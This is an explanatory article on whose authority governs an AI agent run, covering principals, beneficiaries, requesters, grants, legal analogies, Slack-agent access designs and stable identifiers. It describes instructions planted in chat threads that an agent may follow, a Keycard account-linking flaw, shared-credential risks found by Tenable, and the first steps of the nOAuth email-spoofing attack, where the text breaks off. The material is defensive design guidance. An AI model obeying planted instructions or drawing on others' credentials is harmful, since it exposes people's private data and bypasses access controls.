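# Principal and Beneficiary in AI Agent Runs: Whose Authority Governs and Who Receives the Outcome

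## The parties to an agent run and the words for them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, for example by querying a database, sending a message or changing a record. The systems behind those tools give access to particular people and services, so an agent always works with somebody's permissions. The party that lends those permissions is the principal, and the party that receives what the agent produces is the beneficiary. They are often the same person, which makes the difference easy to overlook. When they are different people, whoever builds or audits the system has to know which is which, because the principal's rights affect what the agent may access.

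The ideas of principal and beneficiary are older than language models. Lawyers have long distinguished the person who directs a representative from the person who benefits from the work, and the software companies use to grant access rights has separate fields for the person requesting access and the person receiving it.

At an invented company, a report comparing refunds across regions involves four different sets of permissions. Ana, a finance controller, may read 12 regional ledgers and approve refunds of up to 5,000 euros. The company's agent service may read 8 ledgers and approve nothing. The task template for the comparison allows 3 of those 8 ledgers (North, East and West). Ben, a sales lead, receives the finished report but may see only North's rows.

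Eight words, "principal" and "beneficiary" among them, cover the work, the parties and the records in such a case.

| Word | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A piece of work that someone has authorised, with its limits | Compare refunds in North, East and West |
| Run | One execution of a task, from dispatch to end | This week's comparison |
| Principal | The person, organisation or service whose delegated authority governs the run | Ana |
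| Beneficiary | The party that receives the run's outcome: information, money, an access right or a changed record | Ben |
| Requester | The party that asks for the run, who may be the principal, the beneficiary, both or neither | Ben if he asks for it, Ana if she orders it for him |
| Actor | The agent or service that performs an action under someone's authority | The agent service, when it opens a ledger |
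| Owner | The person, team or service that administers the agent | The engineer who configures the agent service |
| Grant | The record by which a principal delegates part of its authority under stated limits | Ana's recorded permission to read the three ledgers for this comparison |

A task can continue after a run ends. If Ana authorises the comparison once and it is sent out every Monday, there is one task with a new run each week, and her rights may change between runs. A run's effective authority is what it may do once the principal's, agent's, task's and organisation's limits all apply.

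"Owner" has different meanings in different systems. In Entra, Microsoft's identity and access product, an agent's owner is a technical administrator who manages its set-up, configuration and credentials. A separate sponsor has the business responsibility and decides whether the company still needs the agent. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity, but an owner is optional. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for decentralised agent identities, uses "owner" for the accountable human. In that scheme the owner also issues the delegation, so the owner and the principal are the same person. In a shared agent service they can be different people. The engineer who configures Ana's agent may have no ledger access, and owning the agent does not add any to the run.

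The grant, too, goes by other names. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls it a mandate, meaning a record that the principal creates by authorizing the agent and can revoke. It states the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* uses a credential, with the human as issuer and the agent as subject. The credential runs for a fixed period, but the human can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that operate people's accounts on online platforms, adds that delegation concerns how someone exercises a right, not whether the right exists. Ana can therefore lend any or all of her 12 ledgers, but no others.

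### Identity, permission and acting for someone else

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. When the agent service tries to open the North ledger, the ledger system has to establish both. In a common arrangement, an authorization server checks identity and policy, then issues an access token, a usually short-lived credential that the ledger system checks before it allows the request. The enforcement point is the component that finally allows or refuses the action, and it is outside the language model. Identity checks work best with a stable identifier, one that stays the same when a name changes and is never reassigned.

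Verifying a party's identity does not establish what that party is allowed to do. The agent service can prove its identity and still not be allowed to approve a refund of even one euro.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out authorization requirements for agents, calls for every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits, at the time of the request, through delegation from the party behind it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) hold that a delegate exercises an entitlement the principal already has and needs no new one of its own. The conflict between the two papers is only apparent, because the second is about consumers and online platforms. If a platform could demand a separate entitlement for the agent, it could veto a choice that they think belongs to the user.

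Inside a company the two positions are compatible, provided that the agent's own permissions only set an upper limit on its access. The agent service's access to 8 ledgers then limits what Ana can lend it and gives her no access she doesn't already have. But if the company lets any caller use the service's permissions, Ben could ask it for any of the 8 ledgers, even though he is allowed to see only North's rows himself.

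The ledger system also has to identify who is acting. Under delegation, the agent acts with Ana's authority but remains visible as a separate actor, while under impersonation only Ana is visible to the receiving system. Office mail has the same distinction. According to Microsoft, the header of a message sent with the "Send on Behalf" permission shows both the sender and the party for whom they wrote, while "Send As" shows only the group whose address they used.

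For the ledgers, the difference affects both auditing and access control. An auditor who finds only Ana's name in the log cannot tell whether she opened the West ledger herself. During the run, the ledger system treats the request as coming from a controller who may read 12 ledgers, so it has no basis for applying the agent service's limit of 8. Product labels do not reliably show which of the two is happening. Microsoft's *Automatically save sent items in delegator's mailbox in Exchange Online* uses "delegated access" for an assistant's access to a manager's mailbox, whether the assistant sends mail on the manager's behalf or as the manager.

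### Control and benefit in the law

Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard statement in American law of what makes someone a principal. It describes a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty, in which both sides agree that "the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control" (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, treats every element of that definition as indispensable, so a relationship without control may be some other legal relationship but is not agency. DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, means continuing control, in which the principal can give new instructions while the work is under way. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal* instruction, updated in July 2026, gives jurors the same test in plainer words.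 The deciding factor is control, or the right to control, over how the agent performs the services.

A case that DeMott discusses shows that one party can act for another's benefit without being under that party's control. Priceline, an online travel seller, let customers bid for hotel rooms by giving dates, an area, a star rating and a price. It accepted a bid only if it could supply the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), customers argued that Priceline was their agent and owed them that money. They had received the rooms, so in the ordinary sense Priceline had worked for their benefit. The court still found no agency, because customers who had submitted a bid kept no authority over how Priceline booked the room or at what price. In the same year, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by the backers of a California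 ballot initiative that they were defending it in court as agents of the state. The Court held that they had no principal because they answered to no one.

Agency law takes benefit into account after the parties' roles are set. According to the American Law Institute's text, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit (section 8.01) and must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes (section 8.05). The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties, if the agent has disclosed the relevant facts and dealt fairly (section 8.06). By analogy, Ana may agree to have the comparison made for Ben, but the agent still owes its duties to her, and she still decides what information leaves her ledgers.

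A trust separates the two roles more sharply. A trustee holds property and must deal with it for the beneficiary's good, but the beneficiary does not direct the trustee. Greenleaf Trust's *A Trustee is Not the Beneficiary's Agent* (2024) quotes the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, under which an agent is subject to the principal's control, while a trustee "is not subject to the control of the beneficiary". Greenleaf Trust also notes from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts that beneficiaries cannot dismiss a trustee as a principal could dismiss an agent. They can, however, compel the trustee to carry out the trust. The Restatement (Third) of Agency also recognises an "agent-trustee", who holds property in trust but is an agent as well because the person who set up the trust, or one or more beneficiaries, has control over the trustee.

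Ben resembles the beneficiary of a trust in that the work is for him and he does not direct it. He has less power than a trust beneficiary, however, because his place in the run gives him no right to compel anything. Receiving a result confers no authority, so his being on the distribution list does not authorize the agent to read the East ledger or entitle Ben to East's rows.

One legal arrangement does limit its creator's control for someone else's benefit. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13 of the Restatement, a person can give a power as security, for instance to protect someone's title to property, and unless the parties agree otherwise, the giver cannot revoke it at will. The Restatement distinguishes this power from an ordinary agent's authority, which ends when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice.

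The legal comparison has limits. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe duties; the legal agent, if there is one, is the company that deploys it. The paper also doubts that an AI agent has a single principal, because the model's trainer, its host, the developer and the user all influence what it does. This is a serious objection to describing an agent as having undivided loyalty, but it matters less for questions about permissions, since a developer's prompt can shape the agent's work without giving it access to any ledger.

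Control is the harder part of the analogy. In the Priceline case, the court found that limiting a provider's choices in advance was not enough to count as control, and remarked that a nearly instant transaction has no "interim" in which to give instructions. Many agent runs are similar. Ana sets limits beforehand, and the run may end before she can give new instructions. So calling her the principal identifies whose authority the run uses, but a court might still decline to call the relationship agency.

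### Other meanings of "principal"

The sources use "principal" in several senses, and two of them can appear in the same design document. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both agency law and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to AI. In the economic theory, the principal is whoever hands work to someone else, and the problems concern what the principal can observe and how to motivate the other party. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for one user, distinguishes the principal from third parties in a conversation and describes operation records that link an action to the principal under whose authority it occurs. Ana is the principal in this sense.

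Computer security has a broader definition of "principal". *AuthorityLens* (2026) defines a principal as an entity, human or language model, that can receive authorizations and to which others can attribute their use. By that definition Ana, Ben and the agent service are all principals. Microsoft uses the word in a similarly broad sense in "service principal", its term for the identity of an application in its directory. A log entry that lists the agent service as "principal" may therefore be correct and still omit the person whose authority the run used.

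### Requesters, beneficiaries and targets in access software

Identity governance software, which companies use to grant, review and withdraw access rights, had terms for the parties to a request long before AI agents arrived. In Oracle Identity Manager, according to Oracle's *Managing Requests*, a request has a requester, an optional beneficiary and a target entity. If an administrator requests a UNIX account for John Doe, the administrator is the requester, John Doe is the beneficiary and the account is the target. The requester can also be the system, for example when an access policy triggers the request. When a request covers several people or resources, the software splits it after the first approval into child requests, each with one beneficiary and one target. A request for two application accounts for each of two beneficiaries therefore becomes four child requests.

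John Doe ends up with new authority because the outcome of this request is itself an access right and the request was approved. Being the beneficiary gave him no say in the decision, so the case is consistent with the rule that receiving an outcome confers no authority. Oracle's software checks whether the requester can view the item in the catalogue when the request is submitted, and checks whether the beneficiary can have the access only once the request is approved. According to Oracle, a company using its newer cloud product may let beneficiaries approve their own requests for low-risk items, or may send the decision to a manager or the resource's owner. A beneficiary who approves a request in that product can do so because the company's policy made them an approver.

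Agents have now entered this model as recipients. Microsoft's Entra documentation gives three ways in which an agent identity can obtain an access package, a bundle of rights with an approval policy and an end date:

- the agent identity submits a request itself, through a programming interface;
- the agent's sponsor requests the package on its behalf;
- an administrator assigns the package directly.

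According to Microsoft's instructions for managing agents, an owner can also make the request. The designated approvers then review it in up to three stages, and if they approve it, the agent receives access for a limited time. The sponsor gets a notice before the end date and may ask for an extension, which can start a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access expires.

In these requests the agent is the beneficiary. Suppose the agent service got access to its 8 ledgers this way, with its sponsor as the requester, the service as the beneficiary and the ledgers as the target. A month later the same service compares refunds for Ben. It is now the actor, Ana is the principal and Ben is the beneficiary. The roles belong to each transaction, so a system that stores "beneficiary" as a fixed attribute of a person or an agent will get one of these two transactions wrong. Asking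 confers no authority either, as the case of an agent submitting its own request shows. The requester and beneficiary are then the same software, and the approver is the only safeguard between the request and the access.

Oracle uses "target" to mean the resource, but Microsoft's instructions for requests on behalf of employees use it to mean the employee who receives the access, who corresponds to Oracle's beneficiary. The change tracker *Entitlement Management Request Behalf* reproduces those instructions.

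### Where the roles coincide and where they part

In the simplest case, a woman asks an agent to sort her own inbox. She is the requester, the beneficiary, and also the principal, because the agent uses her access to the mailbox. The agent is the actor. A design with a single "user" field works well here, which may be why such a design can last until someone else joins the process.

Suppose an executive's human assistant asks the agent to answer meeting requests in the executive's calendar. The assistant is the requester. The executive is the principal, because the agent uses the executive's mailbox and authority. The executive is probably also the main beneficiary. Even if the assistant types every instruction, the assistant cannot give the agent access to a folder that the executive has kept closed.

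A scheduled report runs without anyone requesting it each time. A post by tharunkumarRTK on a Microsoft community forum describes a report developer who set up an e-mail subscription in Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, for a business user called Chris. Chris had permission to see data for only the United States and Great Britain, but the e-mail showed him every country. The author argues that the software did respect the row-level restrictions, and other advice on the forum explains that the e-mailed image shows what the subscription's owner may see. In the terms of an agent run, the developer was the principal, Chris was the beneficiary, and the schedule took the place of the requester on each delivery. No agent was involved, so the risk comes from the arrangement itself, which is almost exactly Ben's situation.

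In customer service, the person who requests and benefits from an action can be someone other than the principal. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under 300 dollars. The traveller is both requester and beneficiary, but the paper classes them as at best a third party, like someone dealing with another person's representative. The airline is the principal because the agent issues tickets under its authority. Even if a customer asks for a refund and is entitled to it under the fare rules, the agent may pay out only what the airline has authorised.

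## Choosing whose authority governs the run

Before a run starts, the software that dispatches it must select whose permissions the agent will use. Suppose Ben types his request for the refund comparison into a chat channel that Ana also reads. If the run uses Ben's permissions, it can open only North's rows, so it has nothing to compare them with. Ana's permissions would cover all three regions. If the run uses the agent service's own account and nobody has applied the task template, it can read 8 ledgers, no matter who typed the request.

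The dispatching software should set the principal before the model receives any input. If the model could choose between accounts, a sentence hidden in a message or document might cause it to choose the most powerful one.

An agent can run under the authority of the person making the request, the person who started the conversation, the agent itself (through a standing account), the owner of a scheduled job, or everyone present (through the rights they all share). Keycard, Mattermost and Anthropic have each built or proposed a design based on one of the first three options, and all of them make exceptions.

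### The requester

The argument for using the requester's authority starts from agents that use one credential for everybody. In *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, Girouard describes a company with close to 1,000 home-grown agents. Each holds a fixed token that works the same way for every caller, so an auditor can trace an action to a token but not to the requester, whom Girouard calls the missing principal. Girouard writes for Keycard, which sells access control for agents.

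In Keycard's design for Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent keeps its own identity but obtains a new credential for each person's request. The credential covers only what that person may access and expires within minutes. Keycard's service checks the combination of agent, user and target system before issuing the credential, and the log records both the agent and the user. The model's list of tools also depends on who is asking, so two people in one channel can get different tools from the same agent.

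The main benefit of using the requester's credential is that it limits what a successful attack can reach. Keycard's sample agent gives the model up to 200 earlier messages from a thread, and anyone in the channel could have planted an instruction in them. Girouard assumes that the model will sometimes follow it. A standing token would let the planted instruction reach everything the agent can, while the requester's credential limits it to what the requester may already see. How much that helps depends on who asks next. During Ben's request, the instruction could reach North's rows, but if it stays in the thread until Ana asks something, it runs with a finance controller's access.

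The design takes more work to set up and maintain. Each person has to authorise the agent for each system, so 50 people and 6 systems could mean 300 grants, where a shared identity needs far fewer. Slack identifies who sent a message, but it does not supply a credential that other systems accept. The developer therefore has to match each Slack user to an account elsewhere, and a wrong match selects the wrong principal. An early version of Keycard's own agent allowed an attacker to cause a wrong match. Its link for connecting an account contained an unprotected Slack user ID, so the attacker could send a colleague an altered link and attach the colleague's access to the attacker's Slack identity. Keycard fixed the problem by signing the whole request.

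Approval needs the same care, because the person who approves an action may not be the person who asked for it. When a Keycard employee clicked to approve deleting an issue in Linear, a project tracker, the system checked that employee's own rights and refused. If it had treated everyone in the channel as one principal, any member could have authorised the deletion.

Requester authority suits personal assistants and individual requests in a shared channel. It fails when nobody is asking, as in a nightly job, and when the requester, like Ben, has fewer rights than the work needs. Girouard accepts the first limit and recommends using the agent's own identity for scheduled work. She also thinks that identity is usually right for an agent that serves a whole channel, so her case against standing tokens is narrower than the article's title suggests.

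### The person who started the conversation

The requester and the conversation starter are the same person until somebody else joins in. Mattermost, another workplace chat platform, keeps the starter as principal throughout. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* defines four roles:

- the initiator triggers the agent;
- the approver accepts or rejects a proposed use of a tool;
- the executor is the identity under which the tool runs;
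- observers can read the channel but did not trigger the agent.

The same person always fills the first three roles. If Maya asks the agent to look up a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, the agent uses her Jira access. Her colleague Raj can watch the run but cannot approve the agent's actions.

The server enforces the rule by comparing the ID of whoever clicks with the ID stored for the conversation. Even an administrator cannot approve for Maya, and if she never answers, the tool never runs. Mattermost explains that if onlookers could approve, a tool would run with Maya's credentials at someone else's request. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses one party's authority to serve another party who lacks it.

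Keeping one principal makes the log easier to read, since every action in the conversation traces to the person who started it. But if the agent also reads what others write in the thread, their words can influence a run that uses the starter's rights. The starter's approval is then the main protection, but administrators can set each tool to require approval every time, skip it in direct messages only, or skip it everywhere. Mattermost advises administrators to reserve the last setting for read-only tools that check permissions themselves.

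The starter's rights limit only some tools. Some tool servers use OAuth, a standard for letting software act with a person's access, and the agent calls these with the starter's own token. Others use a shared key that an administrator configured. With a shared key, the starter can still decide whether the call happens, but the key determines what the call can reach. An auditor therefore has to check how each tool logs in before assuming that the starter's rights limit it.

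This design is poorly suited to unattended work. When another bot posts a message, no human is available to approve anything, so by default the agent does not respond. If the bot has opted in, the agent can use only the tools that run everywhere without approval. To run a guarded tool on a schedule, Mattermost administrators can either reclassify it after a security review or keep a person involved.

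Starter authority is best for interactive work in which one person stays available to approve each step. In the refund comparison, if Ana starts the conversation, the agent can use her ledger access and only she can approve its steps. If Ben starts it, the agent cannot complete the comparison, even if Ana clicks "Accept".

### The agent's own account

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a principal other than the individual user for shared channels. On 23 June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a beta in which everyone in a Slack channel works with one Claude. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), published the next day, gave two reasons for not borrowing a user's permissions there. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together,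 no single person's permissions are right every time.

In channels, Claude uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it, such as a service account for the company's data warehouse. The administrator sets baseline access for the whole workspace and can add more for particular channels. Claude might have read-only access to the warehouse in a general channel and permission to write to it in the data team's private channel. Everyone in a channel gets the same access through Claude. The organisation is the principal in these runs and delegates through its administrator, while the people in the channel are only requesters.

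By contrast, once a user has connected a Claude account, a one-to-one direct message runs on that account with the user's own permissions. The listed author of the result does not always reflect this. In July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* listed the user as the author of a pull request (a proposed code change) that Claude opened from a direct message. Anthropic now lists the Claude GitHub App as the author, although the session can still reach only the repositories connected to the user's account.

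A standing account works at night and does not depend on one employee's continued access, and an administrator can revoke it in one place. However, what a person can obtain through it is no longer tied to that person's own rights. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that.

*Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by Tenable, a security company with an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, examines the consequences. It describes how the product is meant to work, not a way to break into it. Its main finding is that the product does not link the Slack user who calls Claude to that user's own permissions in the connected service. Choosing a channel's settings and members therefore also determines access. Tenable notes that this benefits administrators, because users cannot bring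 their own privileges into the channel and Claude can write only where the administrator has chosen.

Tenable also found that the agent did not always use its own account. For some services, such as Google Drive, Claude reused the OAuth credential of the administrator who had connected the service, so everyone in the channel could draw on one person's authority. Anthropic now describes connector credentials as belonging to the agent identity and not to any user. Anyone setting up a connector should still check which account gave consent, and use a dedicated account with narrow rights where the service permits one.

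Access can also change without anyone editing a permission. Anthropic warns that anyone who joins a public channel can use the set of permissions attached to it, so the rule for joining determines who has access. An organisation owner can attach permissions to every channel whose name matches a pattern. Anyone who can rename a channel can then change what Claude can reach there by making the name match or stop matching.

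Tenable submitted its report on 30 June, and Anthropic replied a little over two hours later, explaining the access model in detail. After Tenable sent further comments on how administrators configure the product, Anthropic confirmed on 2 July that it had passed them to the product team, but it did not withdraw the access model. Its June post had already announced plans to add approval for individual sensitive actions and an overlay under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, everyone in a channel still has the same access through the channel's connectors.

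For the present model, Anthropic's June post suggests that administrators scope a channel to its least-privileged member. Claude then has no access in the channel that any member lacks, so nobody can use it to get around their own limits. The same post reports that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start. The two approaches conflict when members' rights differ. In a channel with Ana and Ben, generous access could let Claude read 8 ledgers, while the least-privileged setting limits it to North's rows and allows no comparison.

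Tenable's recommendations favour the narrower setting. It advises companies to:

- audit which credentials each channel can use and who can direct Claude there;
- review membership and permissions together;
- attach only what a channel needs and restrict who can invite people;
- use individual users' permissions wherever the work allows it.

Companies can also restrict who may call Claude. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can call it by default, even without a Claude account. Enterprise customers can limit use to certain roles, and Claude then does not receive the text of an excluded person's replies. This restriction reduces the number of requesters but does not change the principal, so the access stays the same.

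### When the requester lends access inside a channel

Claude Tag has since moved part of the way towards Keycard's position. *Claude Tag*, a page of personal notes on the product, dates the change to 24 September 2026. Since then, when a person makes a request in a channel, Claude has been able to use that person's own connected tools once they allow it. In the page's example, Priya asks Claude to check her plan against what her team has delivered. Claude reads the code changes through the channel's access and the plan through Priya's Google Drive account.

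Anthropic limits this access to the requester's own tasks. Claude works with the requester's permissions and records the work under the requester's name. If a colleague makes the same request, Claude may offer to use the colleague's tools but never the first requester's. Scheduled work and anything Claude starts by itself still use the channel's access.

The change reintroduces a risk that the June design avoided. Anthropic had argued that a shared channel with no personal credentials could not give people a way into anyone's private documents. Anthropic explains that anyone in a channel can redirect a running session by replying in its thread. This gains them nothing when everyone has the same access, but it could expose Priya's documents once the session can reach them. Anthropic's answer is that requests from others run on the channel's access and that Claude treats their messages in Priya's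 task as information, not instructions. The first protection limits which credentials are used, but the second depends at least partly on the model behaving as intended.

### A job owner, or everyone present

A scheduled job has no requester on the day it runs, so its authority has to come from another source. One option is the job's owner, the person who set it up or took responsibility for it. This role is different from that of the owner who administers the agent, although one person can hold both. Anthropic's products differ on this. Scheduled routines in Claude Tag run with the channel's access, not their creator's, while scheduled cloud tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, run under an individual user's account.

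Running a recurring job under its owner's authority ties it to a person who understands the work and can answer for it. The owner's access is also usually narrower than that of an account built to serve many jobs. But the job then depends on one person's employment and current rights, and recipients may get whatever the owner can see, as when the Power BI subscription sent Chris figures for every country. Ana's Monday comparison suits this arrangement because she has the necessary access and has agreed to the report.

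The remaining option is to use only the rights that everyone present shares. No one can then learn anything through the agent that they could not have looked up themselves. In the ledgers, Ana and Ben share access only to North's rows.

Scoping a channel to its least-privileged member approximates this rule by hand, but it works only if each member has all the rights of anyone less privileged. If a colleague who may see only West's rows joins Ben in the channel, neither is the less privileged member. Their rights don't overlap, so the agent could read no ledger at all. The common grant also changes whenever someone joins or leaves, and calculating it requires data on every member's rights in every connected system. None of the three designs calculates it automatically. Even Anthropic's planned overlay would check the channel and the requester, but not the other people reading the answer.

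A common grant suits an open channel where people want quick answers from widely shared material, but when the work needs one person's special access, a common grant usually removes that access.

### Calculating the effective authority

Choosing a principal sets the outer limit of a run, and the other limits can only narrow it. In set notation, where ∩ means "what both sets contain":

effective authority = principal's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's limits ∩ organisation's policy

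Each set contains actions on particular resources, such as "read the North ledger" or "approve a refund of 200 euros". The result contains only actions that appear in every set.

Ana may read 12 ledgers and the agent service may read 8, so at most 8 are open to both. The template allows three of these shared ledgers: North, East and West. No other company rule excludes them, so the run may read all three.

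To establish this, software has to compare the named ledgers, because their totals give only an upper limit. An intersection can be no larger than its smallest set, which makes 3 the maximum, but it can be smaller. If Ana's 12 ledgers did not include West, the run could read only 2. If company policy then closed East to automated access during an audit, the run could read only North.

The run cannot approve refunds because the agent service is not permitted to approve any. Raising Ana's limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros or adding refund approvals to the template would not change this.

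The same calculation shows what changes with a different principal.

| Principal | What the principal may read | What the run may read | Refunds the run may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 ledgers | North, East and West | None |
| Ben | North's rows | North's rows | None |
| The agent service | 8 ledgers | North, East and West | None |
| Ana and Ben, through their common rights | North's rows | North's rows | None |

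A run can read the same three ledgers under Ana's authority or the agent service's standing account. If Ana later loses access to West, a new run under her authority can read only two ledgers, while one under the standing account can still read all three. The standing account also lets anyone allowed to start the task obtain the three-ledger comparison without Ana's agreement.

When Ana is the principal, the system does not use Ben's limits to determine the run's authority. It considers them separately when deciding how much of the finished comparison he may see.

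Some products already apply parts of the rule. When a requester has no account in the target system, Keycard's agent can use a service account, but only after Keycard checks its own record of that person's entitlements, so the requester's rights and the service account's rights both apply. Anthropic's planned overlay would combine the channel's settings with the requester's permissions in the same way.

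Claude Tag instead adds its existing sets of permissions together. According to Anthropic, a channel receives everything attached to the channel, to its workspace and to Slack as a whole. This is reasonable when every set describes what the agent may do, and the combined set can then serve as the agent's side of the intersection. Adding permissions across parties is dangerous. If a system added Ana's rights to the agent's, the run could use any right that either of them held, including Ana's power to approve refunds.

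Priya's request is less clear-cut because each step uses one identity, but the task as a whole can draw on both the channel's code and her private documents. An auditor should calculate the limits for each step and also check what information the finished answer combines.

A run must also stop its attempt to access a service when the service rejects its credential. When two credentials apply to the same service, Claude Tag uses the one with the narrowest scope, and if the service rejects it, Claude does not try the other. Otherwise, a run could try each available credential until one worked, and the choice of principal would do little to limit its access.

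### What a principal can lend and a platform can refuse

A principal can lend an agent only the access it holds. If Ana could authorise an agent to open a thirteenth ledger that is closed to her, she could read it by asking for a summary. Even if that ledger were among the service's 8, a run under Ana's authority would still exclude it, because the run can open only ledgers that both Ana and the service can access.

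A person who has a right may not always be allowed to delegate it. A company might trust Ana to approve refunds herself but forbid her to pass that power to software. This is one reason to consider the organisation's policy when working out whose authority governs the run.

An outside platform may also object to the delegate. *Delegation Rights* uses disputes between Amazon and Perplexity and between WeChat and Doubao to show why. A shopping agent can save its user time by comparing products, but it may also put load on the shop's systems, make fraud harder to detect and bypass advertising. An agent in a messaging account can read messages from people who never agreed to its presence. The account holder has a practical and contractual right to read those messages, but the platform may still insist that a human read them.

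Pattison and colleagues would deny platforms a general veto of this kind. *Delegation Rights* compares three rules in an economic model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform has full control, users and agent providers invest too little, because the platform can shut them out after they have invested. If users have full control, agent providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Under the third rule, a middle course called certified delegation, a platform could shut out an agent that failed to meet set standards, but could not refuse one that met them merely for being automated. The standards would include clear authorisation, a way to revoke it, audit records and limits on traffic and data use.

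The model gives a reason to expect each of the simpler rules to go wrong, but its simulations are illustrative and do not measure the two disputes. Certified delegation is only a proposal, so someone building an agent today cannot assume that a user's consent obliges a platform to accept the agent.

The platform's position is a final limit on what an agent may do in a run. If the supplier of the ledger system allowed only human users, Ana's agent would not be allowed to read any ledgers through it, even though the other limits leave three. Having the agent impersonate Ana would hide the software from the supplier, but the access would still not be permitted. *Delegation Rights* likewise does not extend its proposed protection to agents that evade security checks or access controls.

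### Matching the principal to the work

If several rows apply, the narrowest suitable authority is the safer starting point.

| Situation | Principal | Check before dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| One person wants work done with their own files or accounts | The requester | Does the chat identity match the right account in every target system? |
| One person leads a group conversation and can approve each action | The conversation starter | Do any tools use a shared key or run without approval? |
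| A team needs the same access at all hours | The organisation, through the agent's own account | May every member see what the account can reach, and who can join or rename the channel? |
| A recurring job has one person who can answer for it | The job owner | Does the owner still have the necessary rights and agree to the job? |
| People with different rights want answers from shared material | Everyone present, through their common rights | Is the membership current, and is anything left in common? |
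| The requester has too few rights, as when Ben asks for the comparison | Someone who has the rights and agrees to lend them, such as Ana | Is there a grant for this task, and what may the recipient see? |
| The platform does not accept automated access | No one, until the platform permits it | Does the platform offer an approved route for agents? |

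## Naming people, agents, tasks and runs with identifiers that last

Once Ana agrees to lend her access for the refund comparison, the dispatching software has to record whose access the run will use. It needs a lasting identifier for her, not just her name, because Ana may change her name or the company may hire a second Ana, and an auditor reading the log a year later still has to find the right person. The agent and its work need lasting identifiers for the same reason.

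Software refers to people and things by identifiers, which are often strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader. Six things in an agent run need an identifier.

| What it identifies | Who issues it | Example | When to issue a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company's login service | Ana is u-7c41 | For a different person, never for the same person under a new name |
| Beneficiary | The company's login service | Ben is u-20e8 | As for the principal |
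| Agent | The agent platform | a-93bd | When someone sets up a separate agent |
| Task | The dispatching software | t-58 | When someone authorises different work or different limits |
| Run | The dispatching software | r-4107 | At each dispatch, such as every Monday |
| Attempt | The dispatching software | r-4107, attempt 2 | Each time the software tries the same run again |

An attempt can have a plain number because it only has to be unique within its run. Roles change from one run to the next, so they belong in the record's fields, not in the identifiers.

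### What makes an identifier stable

A stable identifier never changes, and its issuer never reassigns it, even after the holder has left. It should also be opaque, meaning nobody can read a name, department or permission from it, so nothing in it goes out of date. It is unique within a named issuer, the service that assigns identifiers and vouches for them.

The identifier is unique only within its issuer, so a record needs both the issuer and the identifier. User 1042 at the company's login service and user 1042 at a supplier's may be different people. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account from another, calls the identifier the subject. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* makes the issuer and subject together the only identifier for a user that an application can rely on to be stable and unique. The standard prohibits using an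 email address, phone number, preferred username or display name for this purpose. It also lets an issuer give one person's old email address to somebody else.

Suppose Ana, the finance controller, moves to a subsidiary and gets a new email address. The company then hires another Ana, in marketing, and gives her the old address. If the agent system filed the ledger grant under the email address, the new employee could log in and become the principal for the refund comparison, and the finance controller would lose her grant. If the system filed the grant under the login service's issuer and the finance controller's subject, u-7c41, the new employee's login would not match it because she has a different subject.

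The controller's login and grant would still match, even though she has changed jobs and perhaps should no longer lend access to those ledgers. A stable identifier keeps the grant attached to the right person, but someone still has to decide whether that person should keep it.

Email addresses are still useful for delivery. The system can store Ben's identifier as the beneficiary and look up his current email address just before sending.

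An identifier can be opaque without being stable. The bug report *OIDC sub claim is not stable* describes a subject that GitLab, a code-hosting service, produced by scrambling a user's ID with a secret server key. The result revealed nothing about the user, but if the key changed, every user's subject would change too. Anyone choosing a login service for agent grants should therefore ask how it generates its subjects.

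Some identifiers are meant to be temporary. The OpenID Foundation (2025) published a proposal for ephemeral subjects, which do not permanently identify a user. Even these must be unique over time, because otherwise an application could link two people to one record. An ephemeral subject might suit someone who collects a single result, but it could not hold a grant that Ana renews every quarter.

Two logs can also be hard to compare even when the issuer and subject are stable. Microsoft's Entra gives each application a different subject for the same person. Ana would have one subject in the ledger system and another in the reporting tool, so an auditor comparing their logs would take her for two people. The company needs its own protected table that links the two subjects.

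### How nOAuth exploited email addresses

An attacker can cause deliberately the mix-up that a reused address causes by accident. In June 2023, Descope, a company that sells login software, disclosed a flaw that it named nOAuth. The flaw was in applications that offered a "Log in with Microsoft" button and then used the email address in Microsoft's reply to find the user's account. The attack worked as follows:

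1. The attacker creates a separate Microsoft directory and, as its administrator, gives one of its users the victim's email address. Microsoft does not require proof that the user controls the address.
2. The attacker opens the vulnerable application and logs in through Microsoft as that user.
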